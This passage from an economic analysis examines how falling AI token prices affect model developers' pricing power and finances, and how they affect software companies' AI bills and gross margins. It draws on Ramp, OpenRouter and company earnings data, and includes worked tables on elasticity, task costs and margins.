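Developers' price cuts account for part of this. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, a rare case of a large cut to a model already on sale, and Anthropic announced cuts too. Customers also chose cheaper models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that companies were setting defaults that steer employees from frontier models toward mid-tier ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet.

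The move away from frontier models can't explain most of the recent fall. If frontier models went from 53% of usage to 45% and every price stayed the same, the average price would fall by at most 15%, even if all other models were free. But from 1 August to early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to $0.48, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to $0.90. The rest of the fall must have come from price cuts, moves between models of the same tier, or a change in the kind of tokens customers used.

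Cached tokens, which are stored text that a model reuses, probably matter a good deal. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that AI agents reuse large amounts of stored text, which costs much less than new text. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic cut the price of reading stored text from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens when it announced Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but left its main prices at $10 for input and $50 for output. The cost of an agent step that rereads 100,000 stored tokens, takes in 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000 would fall 44%, from 17 cents to 9.5 cents. A short question with no stored text would cost the same as before. An index of input and output prices would not include this saving.

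When agents reuse more text, the effective price can fall without developers losing pricing power, because stored text also costs them less to process. The 41% drop therefore overstates how far competition has weakened their pricing power. The popularity of mid-tier models is better evidence of a limit on what they can charge. Ramp's monthly letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, reported that a month after its release, Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market, made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Fable 5's list price was about twice that of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

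Kharazian concludes that Fable 5 showed the limit of what businesses will pay for AI, but one month of data is weak support for that. Some buyers had reasons other than price to hold back. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions concerns about how Anthropic retains data from Fable. A model that did something businesses valued far more could also sell for a higher price. The evidence does show that in mid-2026 the best model, at double a rival's price, did not win most of its own developer's customers. Effective prices tended to jump when a new flagship model was released and then fall, which fits the short-lived lead in the OpenRouter data.

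Anthropic's accounts show a much smaller effect from price cuts alone. According to the company's amended securities filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Without the discounts and lower prices, it would have grown about 52%, so they reduced third-quarter revenue by around 3%.

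Ramp's 22% is larger partly because customers who choose a cheaper model lower the effective price without receiving a discount. Epoch AI's 47% per quarter is larger still because it counts better models sold at the old price, and these don't reduce a developer's revenue. Anthropic's customers seem to have received most of the progress as better models at the old price.

Total spending is the more worrying sign for developers. Kharazian told Phillips that in August and September, for the first time, businesses used more tokens without spending more on them. Until then, rising use had more than made up for falling prices. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and Anthropic's revenue grew strongly over the whole quarter.

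### How open-weight models limit prices

Few businesses use the cheapest alternatives. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. Ramp found that 6.1% of businesses that already use AI pay for platforms that provide open-weight models, including some Chinese ones. Even with so few users, these models may still have a significant effect on what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

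*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models can determine prices without winning market share. If an open-weight model can process an invoice for 1 cent, and testing, hosting and moving to it would add the equivalent of half a cent per invoice, the developer of an equally good closed model can charge up to 1.5 cents. At 1.4 cents, its customers have no reason to leave, so the open-weight model has no users, but the closed model would cost more if customers didn't have the option of switching.

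OpenAI seems to watch the prices of open-weight models. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that the 80% cut had made GPT-5.6 Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. Those models may not have caused the cut, since OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic and Google. Ramp's index can't separate the two explanations because it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that moves its work to an open-weight model drops out of the average instead of lowering it. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, attributes part of the fall in his company's index to such moves, but that explanation doesn't apply directly to Ramp's.

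DeepSeek's January 2025 release shows how such a limit might operate. The Chinese company priced its model at about a tenth of what established competitors charged. Zhang and colleagues found that the posted prices of models already on sale barely moved over the following eight weeks. If DeepSeek did force prices down, it did so mainly through the models that other developers launched afterward. Most quality-adjusted price falls have also come from new models.

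The limit applies only to work that open-weight models can do well enough. Ramp puts them a few months behind the frontier, so no open-weight model matches a new flagship for that long. The supply of open-weight models doesn't depend on their earning a profit. Patience reports that in October, three days after releasing a closed frontier model, Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two desktop computers. Meta makes no money directly from either model. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it, even if the company later withdraws them.

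### What the leading developers still hold

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the claim that AI has become a commodity. Its effective price had stayed at or above roughly 90 cents since June, and in September it was about 1.9 times OpenAI's. The price falls since 1 August imply that the ratio was only about 1.5 at the start of that month.

Businesses kept buying anyway. In July, 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic for AI and 39.7% paid OpenAI, by Ramp's count. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers it already had a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

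Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power but that its advantage is shrinking, because OpenAI is winning a growing share of tokens with lower prices. Prices per token are also an imperfect comparison, because Anthropic's customers may do more difficult work, or its models may need fewer tokens to finish a job. Anthropic's premium could then reflect better value rather than a wider gap between price and cost.

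A developer keeps its market position longer than any one of its models does. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Much of the revenue a model loses this way can go to the same company's newer model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its lead in capability takes between 12 and 17 months to halve, compared with 12 weeks for an individual model's revenue share. However, a developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

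Tabarrok points out that the leading developers' own models keep getting cheaper at each level of performance, which also helps those developers. If new techniques cut their costs as fast as competition cuts their prices, they can match an open-weight rival's prices and keep the same percentage margin. They would then earn less on each answer and need to sell far more answers to make the same total profit.

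Capability may also explain more of Anthropic's recent slowdown than price does. Mowshowitz thinks the company's models compared less well with competitors' in the third quarter, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth. If that's right, customers left for better models and might have done so even if Anthropic had charged less.

### Whether investors are paying for low prices

If developers charge less than it costs them to serve customers, prices could rise once investors stop covering the difference. Software companies would then have built products around prices that could not last. Axios reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money, which gives this worry some basis.

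A developer can lose money in two ways. It may charge less for each answer than the computing costs, so it loses more with every sale. Or it may earn money on each answer but spend more than those earnings on research and on training its next model, in which case extra sales help to pay for the research.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts point to the second case. Its operating expenses, which include research as well as the cost of serving customers, were $17.5 billion against revenue of $17.0 billion. That left an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Without $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, which is unrelated to the price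 of tokens. In the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz, the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used.

If Anthropic had charged 3.3% more and sold the same amount, it would have had no operating loss for the quarter. A subsidy that small can't explain much of a several-fold fall in prices. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives an 85% margin, but that figure must leave out most of the company's spending, since Anthropic came close to breaking even overall.

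Anthropic's costs rose because it spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that the company arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents short-term capacity when demand or research outgrows it. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan. A company with strong pricing power could have passed some of the extra cost on to customers. Anthropic instead lowered prices and gave discounts, though it may have expected the capacity shortage to end.

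These accounts don't rule out every form of subsidy. An average can hide a product sold at a loss, such as a flat-rate subscription with very heavy users, although MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from metered tokens. Suppliers may also charge Anthropic less than their own costs. Even if Anthropic is near break-even, that doesn't show that OpenAI, which charges about half as much per token, covers its costs.

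Future costs leave more room for doubt. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

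If demand disappointed, a developer that had already committed to pay for its computers would have good reason to cut prices in the short run, because any price above the small extra cost of running the computers brings in more than leaving them idle. Higher prices become more likely later, if some developers fail or stop competing, leaving the survivors with fewer rivals.

### What a price rise would do to software companies

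AI developers have raised prices before, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek with V4 Flash. A broader increase would hurt a software company more if its AI bill were larger. The table compares two hypothetical companies, each with $100 in revenue and $20 in direct costs other than AI. One spends $5 on AI and the other spends $40.

| Change in AI prices | Gross margin, $5 AI bill | Gross margin, $40 AI bill |
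|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 40% |
| Up 3.3% | 74.8% | 38.7% |
| Up 50% | 72.5% | 20% |
| Doubled | 70% | 0% |

The company with the small bill could absorb the increase even if its bill doubled. The other company would have no money left for programmers or sales staff, so it would have to raise its own prices, limit use or find a cheaper model.

Open-weight models would limit the effect of a price increase on routine work, since competition among hosts should keep their prices close to cost, though a general shortage of computing power would raise that cost too. A coding assistant that needs a frontier model has fewer suppliers to choose from and is also the kind of product most likely to have a larger bill. If the company that makes it has sold fixed-price annual subscriptions, the company would bear the whole increase until its customers renewed.

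## Whether software companies' AI bills fall

A price cut by a model developer changes only one of the three numbers that make up a software company's AI bill:

AI bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

A company whose product drafts replies to customers' emails might produce 100,000 replies a month. If each reply uses 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $4 on average, the company pays $2,000 a month. The table shows two scenarios for the next year.

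| | Now | Same quality and volume | Newer model, more replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per month | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens per reply | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $4 | $0.31 | $4 |
| Monthly bill | $2,000 | $154 | $16,000 |
| Cost per reply | 2 cents | 0.15 cents | 8 cents |

If the company keeps quality and volume fixed, its bill falls by the full 13-fold. In the table, all of that fall comes from a lower price per token, although some of it could come from shorter answers. If the company instead moves to a newer model at the same price per token, that model may use four times as many tokens per reply because it reasons at length and looks things up before it writes. If the company also generates twice as many replies, its bill rises eightfold.

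Premise 3 is about the cost of each unit of work, so the extra tokens count against it because they raise the cost of each reply from 2 cents to 8. The extra replies don't count against it, and the company probably has more customers paying for them.

### Paying the same for a better model

A company may have little choice about upgrading. Once a rival's product writes better replies, customers expect the same quality, and saving a cent or two per reply isn't worth losing them. OpenRouter's records suggest that software companies do upgrade. Zhang and colleagues found that an aging model loses share because the applications using it switch to other models, not because those applications lose ground to others.

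New versions of AI models often cost the same as the ones they replace, which makes upgrading easy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, which launched at nearly identical prices. The paper uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. During 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, with no clear downward trend. The models they used got much better over the same year. The model that produced the median token scored 0.30 on a composite index of benchmarks at the start and 0.44 at the end.

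*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, reports that the price of a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. They write that companies used the savings for "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", as quoted in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

Zhang and colleagues report that the average price paid fell 17% a year, while the price at constant quality fell 71%. The gap between these rates reflects the same choice. If the email company used the same number of tokens, its $2,000 bill would fall to $1,660 after a year at the first rate, or $580 at the second.

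Not every product needs the newest model, though. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. Translation users paid $0.17 per million input tokens, while users working on search engine optimization paid $1.40. About 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best available model scored above 0.7. Pressure to upgrade is therefore strong in programming and weak in some other uses.

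### Why newer models use more tokens

The cost of a task can rise even when the price per token stays flat. Gundlach and colleagues found that achieving a fixed benchmark score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. As an extreme case, they cite OpenAI, which spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test.

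Some of the progress on benchmarks came from this extra spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose at constant cost. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement. It made much less difference in competition mathematics and software repair, possibly because developers improved those skills through training methods that don't directly make answers more expensive.

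Agents also add tokens by resending earlier text at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of new text, the first step sends 2,000 tokens, the second sends 4,000, and the tenth sends 20,000. Together, the ten steps send 110,000 tokens, 55 times as many as a single step. Discounts on stored text offset much of this increase. If rereading stored text costs a fortieth of the normal input price, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1, the ten steps cost about 11 times as much as one, ignoring any charge for storing the text.

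Few software companies run their products at the most expensive settings, so the 3- to 18-fold range probably overstates the rise in a typical bill. The range also covers 2024 and 2025. By October 2026, Ramp's Kharazian was listing models that use few tokens for particular business tasks among the forces pushing AI spending down (*AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, 2026).

### When lower prices raise total spending

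Lower prices also encourage people to use more AI. Economists measure this response with price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% price cut raises use by 0.5%, the elasticity is -0.5, often written without the minus sign as 0.5.

Spending is price times quantity, so it rises after a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1. With a constant elasticity *e*, a 13-fold price cut multiplies use by 13 to the power *e* and spending by 13 to the power (*e* − 1).

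| Elasticity | Use after a 13-fold price cut | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | down 72% |
| 0.7 | 6 times as much | down 54% |
| 1 | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 17 times as much | up 29% |
| 1.5 | 47 times as much | 3.6 times as much |

Whether cheaper AI lowers or raises the total therefore depends on small differences around 1. Demirer and colleagues use the same condition to test for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it overall.

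The estimates come from open-weight models that several hosts sell at different prices. Comparing all these offers on the same day gives an elasticity of 0.55, but that figure mixes better and worse models. Comparing hosts of the same model gives 1.08. The most careful estimate, which also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

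Price cuts raise total spending only if the elasticity of total demand is above 1. The estimate of 1.11 is slightly above that, but it includes customers who switch between hosts of the same model, and their switching doesn't add to total use. Some of this switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses hosts partly by price. The elasticity of total demand should therefore be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

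Zhang and colleagues put the elasticity for a typical model version at about 0.7. Their figure includes customers who come from rivals. It may be too low, because expensive models may have advantages the data don't capture, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

Neither estimate covers the long run. A company may take a year to decide to build a product around AI, and a study of daily price differences can't detect that decision. IMD compares AI to internet bandwidth, where the price of sending a megabyte collapsed but companies kept spending because they moved from email to video. Spending on AI could hold up in the same way, although one example doesn't show that it will.

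OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. Falling prices alone can't plausibly explain this growth. If the 17% annual fall in the average price caused all of it, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 19. Even using the 71% annual fall in price at constant quality, the elasticity would have to be almost 3. Better models, new customers and the spread of agents must account for much of the increase. By 2026, coding and general-purpose agents dominated OpenRouter's largest applications.

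The total is also a poor guide to a typical software company's bill, because a new customer adds tokens to the marketplace without raising anyone else's bill. Its growth is not only due to OpenRouter becoming more popular, however. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter's volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products.

### What businesses spend on AI

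Ramp's records are more useful here than a marketplace total because they track the spending of individual businesses. According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, about as fast as Epoch AI's measure of the cost of fixed AI performance fell.

Some of that growth came from companies that treated token use as a goal in itself. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the spending to more value for customers. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal token-use leaderboards in May.

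Spending at the most AI-intensive firms then dipped. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the median among the top 1% of firms at $7,205 per employee per month in August, down 9.7% from $7,976 in July. August is a holiday month, and the top 1% is a small group whose figures Ramp often revises, so the fall could have been temporary. Growth had resumed by October, when the top 1% spent 9% more than in September, reaching a median of $10,200, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Because of the revisions, comparing the August and October medians may not give a reliable growth rate.

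Growth was much slower across all businesses, with total AI spending up 1.65% in October. Token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. The 13-fold rise in the year to January works out to about 24% a month. Kharazian also reported that the average price per token fell 21% over the latest month. Since spending still rose by 1% or 2%, businesses must have used over 25% more tokens. Higher use almost exactly offset the lower price. An elasticity near 1 would have this effect, but use was probably growing for other reasons too.

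Most businesses spend far less than these heavy users. Among businesses on Ramp, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, and 1% of firms provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. That average gives more weight to large employers, so it is not comparable with Ramp's median.

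Ramp's figures are only indirect evidence for premise 3, because they cover all kinds of businesses and many kinds of AI use. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and much of this pays for coding agents, which help write software but don't run inside the finished product. Kharazian says engineering spending has fallen from its summer high even though usage is rising. Customer support teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because of chatbots. Chatbots are more like the email product than coding agents are, and Kharazian expects this kind of work to move to cheaper, faster models.

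### Retries, tools and human checking

The AI bill is only part of the cost per completed task, meaning everything a company spends to get one acceptable result. If staff check every attempt and the company repeats any that fail, then:

Cost per completed task = (inference + tools + checking) ÷ success rate

The division accounts for retries, because a task that succeeds half the time takes two attempts on average. In the table below, each attempt uses $0.10 of other software, and checking a result costs $0.90.

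| Choice of model | Inference per attempt | Success rate | Results checked | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | $0.50 | 75% | all | $2.00 |
| Equally good model, 13-fold cheaper | $0.04 | 75% | all | $1.38 |
| Cheap model that fails more often | $0.04 | 55% | all | $1.89 |
| Better model at the current price | $0.50 | 95% | all | $1.58 |
| Better model, fewer checks | $0.50 | 95% | one in five | $0.82 |

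A 13-fold fall in the cost of inference cuts the total cost by only 31%, and most of that saving disappears if the cheap model fails more often. A better model at the old price doesn't lower the AI bill for each attempt, but it cuts the total cost by 59% if it is reliable enough for the company to check only one result in five, not counting any damage from missed mistakes. A company can therefore have a good reason to keep paying the old price for AI, because the better model lowers its other costs.

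How fast checking will decline is unclear. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) looked at when Ramp's customers use AI. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Use should hold up on weekends if agents mostly work without people, so Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

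The weekday peak is better evidence that people start the work than that they check it. A support chatbot that ran on its own would also be busiest on weekdays if that was when its customers wrote in. Zhu's inconclusive per-task index can't settle the matter because it leaves out human checking.

### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Companies that do lower their bills often split the work between cheap and expensive models. A request that costs 1.1 cents on GPT-6 Sol costs a twentieth as much on GPT-6 Luna, so a company that moves 80% of its requests from Sol to Luna cuts its bill by 76%.

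The company has to know which requests are easy. It can sort them in advance, or try Luna first and pass failures to Sol. If Luna fails on a fifth of requests, the bill still falls by 75%, but the company needs a reliable way to spot bad answers. Paying someone to read every answer would cost far more than the fraction of a cent saved on each one.

After the split, the remaining Sol requests make up 83% of the bill. Another 13-fold fall in Luna's price would save the company only about 15%, so its bill depends mainly on the cost of difficult work.

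The AI assistant company Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. Lindy said this saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many of its main uses, though it gave no detailed accounts.

Harvey, which sells AI software for legal work, published more precise figures. It gave the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 extra training and tested it on 100 legal tasks. Kimi fully passed 15 of them at a total cost of $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14 at a cost of $954. That is $5.60 of inference per fully passed task with Kimi and $68 with Opus, about 12 times as much. The one-task difference in passes is too small to mean much. The costs exclude Kimi's extra training. They also exclude any checking by lawyers, which matters a great deal when a model does not fully pass about 85% of the tasks.

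Many companies were slow to use such options. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, just over half of the firms used a single model in any given month of mid-2025. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model, which looks more like testing a second model than dividing up the work. On OpenRouter, open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet their share of tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Buyers may have found the cheaper models worse in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, or worried about privacy and support.

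The later move toward mid-tier defaults was also limited. The most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending in Kharazian's October data, up slightly from 67.7% the month before.

### Which bills fall

A company's AI bill falls when the cost of each task drops by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows. For example, a product that reads invoices might need only the performance of a two-year-old model. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching scores of that age falls 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, a company that processes 30% more invoices after a year would still see its bill fall by 72%, but only if it tests cheaper models and switches to them. If it keeps its existing model and that model's price falls 7%, its bill rises by 21%.

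The invoice company also benefits from a limit on demand, because its customers don't receive more invoices when reading them becomes cheaper. A research assistant has no such limit, so if each search becomes 10 times cheaper and users run 20 times as many, the bill doubles, even though the cost of each search has fallen as premise 3 requires.

A company that sells a coding assistant to customers who insist on the newest model is in the worst position. At the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, its cost per task triples in a year, so its AI bill rises sixfold if use also doubles. The company could lower the bill by giving routine edits to a small model, or by staying with last year's model if customers no longer notice the difference.

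## What cheaper AI does to software companies' margins

When a software company's AI bill falls, the company can keep the saving or pass it on to customers by lowering prices. The saving can't exceed the original bill.

Suppose two companies each charge $100 a month for a subscription and spend $15 of that on direct costs other than inference, such as hosting and customer support. The first company also spends $20 on inference, while the second spends $2. The table shows how a 13-fold fall in the cost of inference could affect each of them.

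| | Price | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$20 AI bill** | $100 | $35 | $65 | 65% |
| Company keeps the saving | $100 | $16.54 | $83.46 | 83% |
| Customers get the saving | $81.54 | $16.54 | $65 | 80% |
| Use grows 13-fold | $100 | $35 | $65 | 65% |
| **$2 AI bill** | $100 | $17 | $83 | 83% |
| Company keeps the saving | $100 | $15.15 | $84.85 | 85% |
| Customers get the saving | $98.15 | $15.15 | $83 | 85% |
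| Use grows 13-fold | $100 | $17 | $83 | 83% |

The first company's gross margin rises from 65% to 80% even if it passes the whole saving on to customers, because the same $65 of gross profit is a larger share of a lower price. A rising gross margin is therefore poor evidence that a company is keeping the savings. Gross profit in dollars is a better guide, since it pays for programmers and sales staff.

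For the second company, even free AI would add only two points to the margin. Some very large software companies may be closer to this case than to the first. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), reports that Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, expects to pay Anthropic about $300 million for tokens this year. That is 0.6% of its expected revenue of about $46.3 billion. Salesforce may also buy AI from other suppliers, and its own programmers, whose costs don't affect gross margin, may use some of the tokens.

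Most of the first company's margin gain comes from switching models at all, so the exact speed of the price fall matters less. If the company needs only two-year-old performance, whose cost falls 4.7-fold a year, its margin reaches 81% instead of 83%. If it never switches models and its current model's price falls 7%, its margin reaches only 66%.

### Who keeps the saving

Pass-through is the share of a cost change that shows up in the seller's price. It depends heavily on whether competitors get the same saving.

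Suppose two companies sell the same product for $100 and earn $65 per customer, and then both save $18.46 per customer on inference. If one cuts its price to $95 to win the other's customers, it still earns $78.46 on each customer, well above what it earned before. The other company has the same reason to go lower. If competition had already held them both to $65 per customer, they will keep undercutting each other until the price is near $81.54, where they earn $65 again.

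If only one company has the saving, its rival can't match a price cut for long. The first company can leave its price at $100 and keep the $18.46 saving, or lower its price by a dollar or two to gain customers. Even a seller with no competitors usually passes on some of the saving. In the textbook case of straight-line demand, its most profitable price falls by half of the saving, because each extra customer now costs less to serve.

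Most of the saving from falling AI prices is also available to a company's rivals, who can buy from the same developers at posted prices. A company that switches to a cheaper model before its competitors can keep the saving for a while, and many companies have been slow to switch. Harvey saved money by training its own version of an open-weight model, and that saving may last longer because a competitor would have to repeat the training.

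In *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) quotes an unnamed software chief executive who thinks that finding a valuable use for AI doesn't guarantee lasting high profits, and that companies have to keep cutting the cost of delivering it. 刘 adds that cheaper models, better open-weight models and more competitors could all push down the price of AI applications.

Intercom cut the price of Fin, its customer-service agent, from $2 to $0.99 per resolved case, according to Activant Capital's *The Digital Payroll* (2026). Activant, an investment firm, doesn't attribute the cut to cheaper inference, and Intercom may have made it to win more customers. Without knowing how much Intercom's own costs fell, we can't tell how much of any savings it passed on to customers.

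Model developers that sell their own applications add to the pressure on margins, because they pay the cost of computing while software companies pay the developer's price. To win customers, a developer can pass on more of a saving than a software company receives.

### What protects a seller

A company can keep a saving that its competitors also get if its customers would find it hard to leave. Replacing a payroll or accounting system means moving years of records, retraining staff and risking a failure during the change. A customer may not do all that to save $18 a month.

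Buyers' plans fit this account. In March 2026 the investment bank Jefferies asked heads of corporate IT which existing spending they would probably cut to make room for AI. According to 钛媒体, 71% named IT services and the firms that install systems, only 12% named back-office applications, and none named security software. But the question was about cutting purchases, and a customer not planning to leave may still bargain for a discount.

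Data can also protect a seller. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, argues that AI products differ less in their models than in how well they account for how a particular business operates. A company that already holds a customer's orders, contracts and approval rules has an advantage here, although Klein has an obvious interest in saying so. PodRocket's *ICONIQ State of AI* reports that 49% of about 300 executives surveyed by the investment firm ICONIQ named the application itself, meaning its design and its fit with how people work, as their main advantage over competitors.

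Regulation slows new software sellers in some departments. The software company BetterCloud found that 84% of IT departments were testing or using autonomous agents, compared with only 17% in finance and purchasing and 10% in legal. 钛媒体 suggests that work involving payments, audits or legal responsibility needs strict permissions and checks, which established sellers already provide.

Distribution may be the most valuable protection, because established software companies can offer AI to customers they already bill. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed businesses in September and found that 22% of their new AI spending came out of existing software budgets. Of that 22%, 13 percentage points went to AI upgrades from vendors they already used, and 9 went to AI startups.

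But AI also makes it easier for customers to leave. Snowflake, which stores companies' data and charges for the computing they use to analyze it, offers AI tools that help new customers move from other systems. In its latest quarter, 55% of migrations used them, up from 43% the quarter before. Cisco moved 1.2 petabytes of business data to Snowflake with the help of its coding agent and finished a year early. The transport company Flix replaced a set of software subscriptions with Snowflake's AI assistant. Snowflake chose these examples to impress investors, but each describes another seller losing a customer that switching costs should have protected. The consultancy Deloitte expects trust and familiarity to help established companies but warns that low switching costs could push customers toward newer ones.

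### Three companies' results

Snowflake, Salesforce and C3.ai published results on 2 December 2026 for the quarter that ended on 31 October. Only Snowflake's results clearly show AI lowering a margin.

Snowflake's product revenue rose 45% from a year earlier, to $1.68 billion, while its product gross margin fell from 76% to 72.6%. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), management linked the decline to AI workloads, which earn a lower margin than Snowflake's older computing business. These adjusted margins exclude stock-based pay and some other costs.

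Snowflake's margin fell faster than the company had planned. In May, it forecast a 75% margin for the full year. The margin was still 74.7% in the second quarter, according to Pulse 2.0's *Snowflake*, but the company now expects 73.5% for the year. The new finance chief, Brad Floering, said the latest cut to the forecast was mainly because AI products sold better than expected.

Snowflake's quarterly adjusted gross profit on its products rose 39% in a year, from $879 million to about $1.22 billion, based on a 72.6% margin in the latest quarter. The company kept about 65 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as gross profit, compared with 76 cents of each dollar a year earlier.

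Snowflake's adjusted operating margin, which also deducts research, sales and administration, rose by 5.8 percentage points to 17%. Slower hiring helped, as the company had added 353 employees since the start of its financial year, compared with about 1,200 in the same period a year earlier. Under ordinary accounting rules, it still lost $229 million, down from $294 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*).

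Management says winning users for its AI products matters more than margin for now. It plans to negotiate lower prices with model developers and cloud companies, and to run open-weight models on its own chips. It also charges by use, so when a customer runs more AI, revenue rises along with cost.

Salesforce's results are harder to connect to AI prices. Revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, but $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Excluding Informatica, growth was about 9%, according to 刘. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports that operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%, while operating cash flow fell 29% to $1.6 billion.

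A company's margin can rise in the same quarter that its cash flow falls, because cash flow depends on when customers pay and when bills come due. Salesforce's free cash flow, which also deducts spending on equipment, fell 33% to about $1.5 billion. Analysts had expected $1.94 billion, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). These figures don't show that AI bills caused the fall, and $300 million a year for tokens is too little to explain most of a drop of more than $600 million in one quarter.

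C3.ai, which sells AI applications to large organizations, had the lowest adjusted gross margin of the three, at 45%, down from 54% a year earlier. The margin shrank because revenue fell 29%, from $75.1 million to $53.2 million, while the adjusted direct costs implied by those margins fell only about 14%, from $34 million to $29 million.

Lost sales therefore explain the lower margin better than the price of AI does. Even the 54% margin was low compared with the company's past margins. Alpha Spread attributes this to many early-stage installations and spending on support staff. Costs did rise by about $3 million in the latest quarter while revenue was almost flat, and AI use could account for part of that increase.

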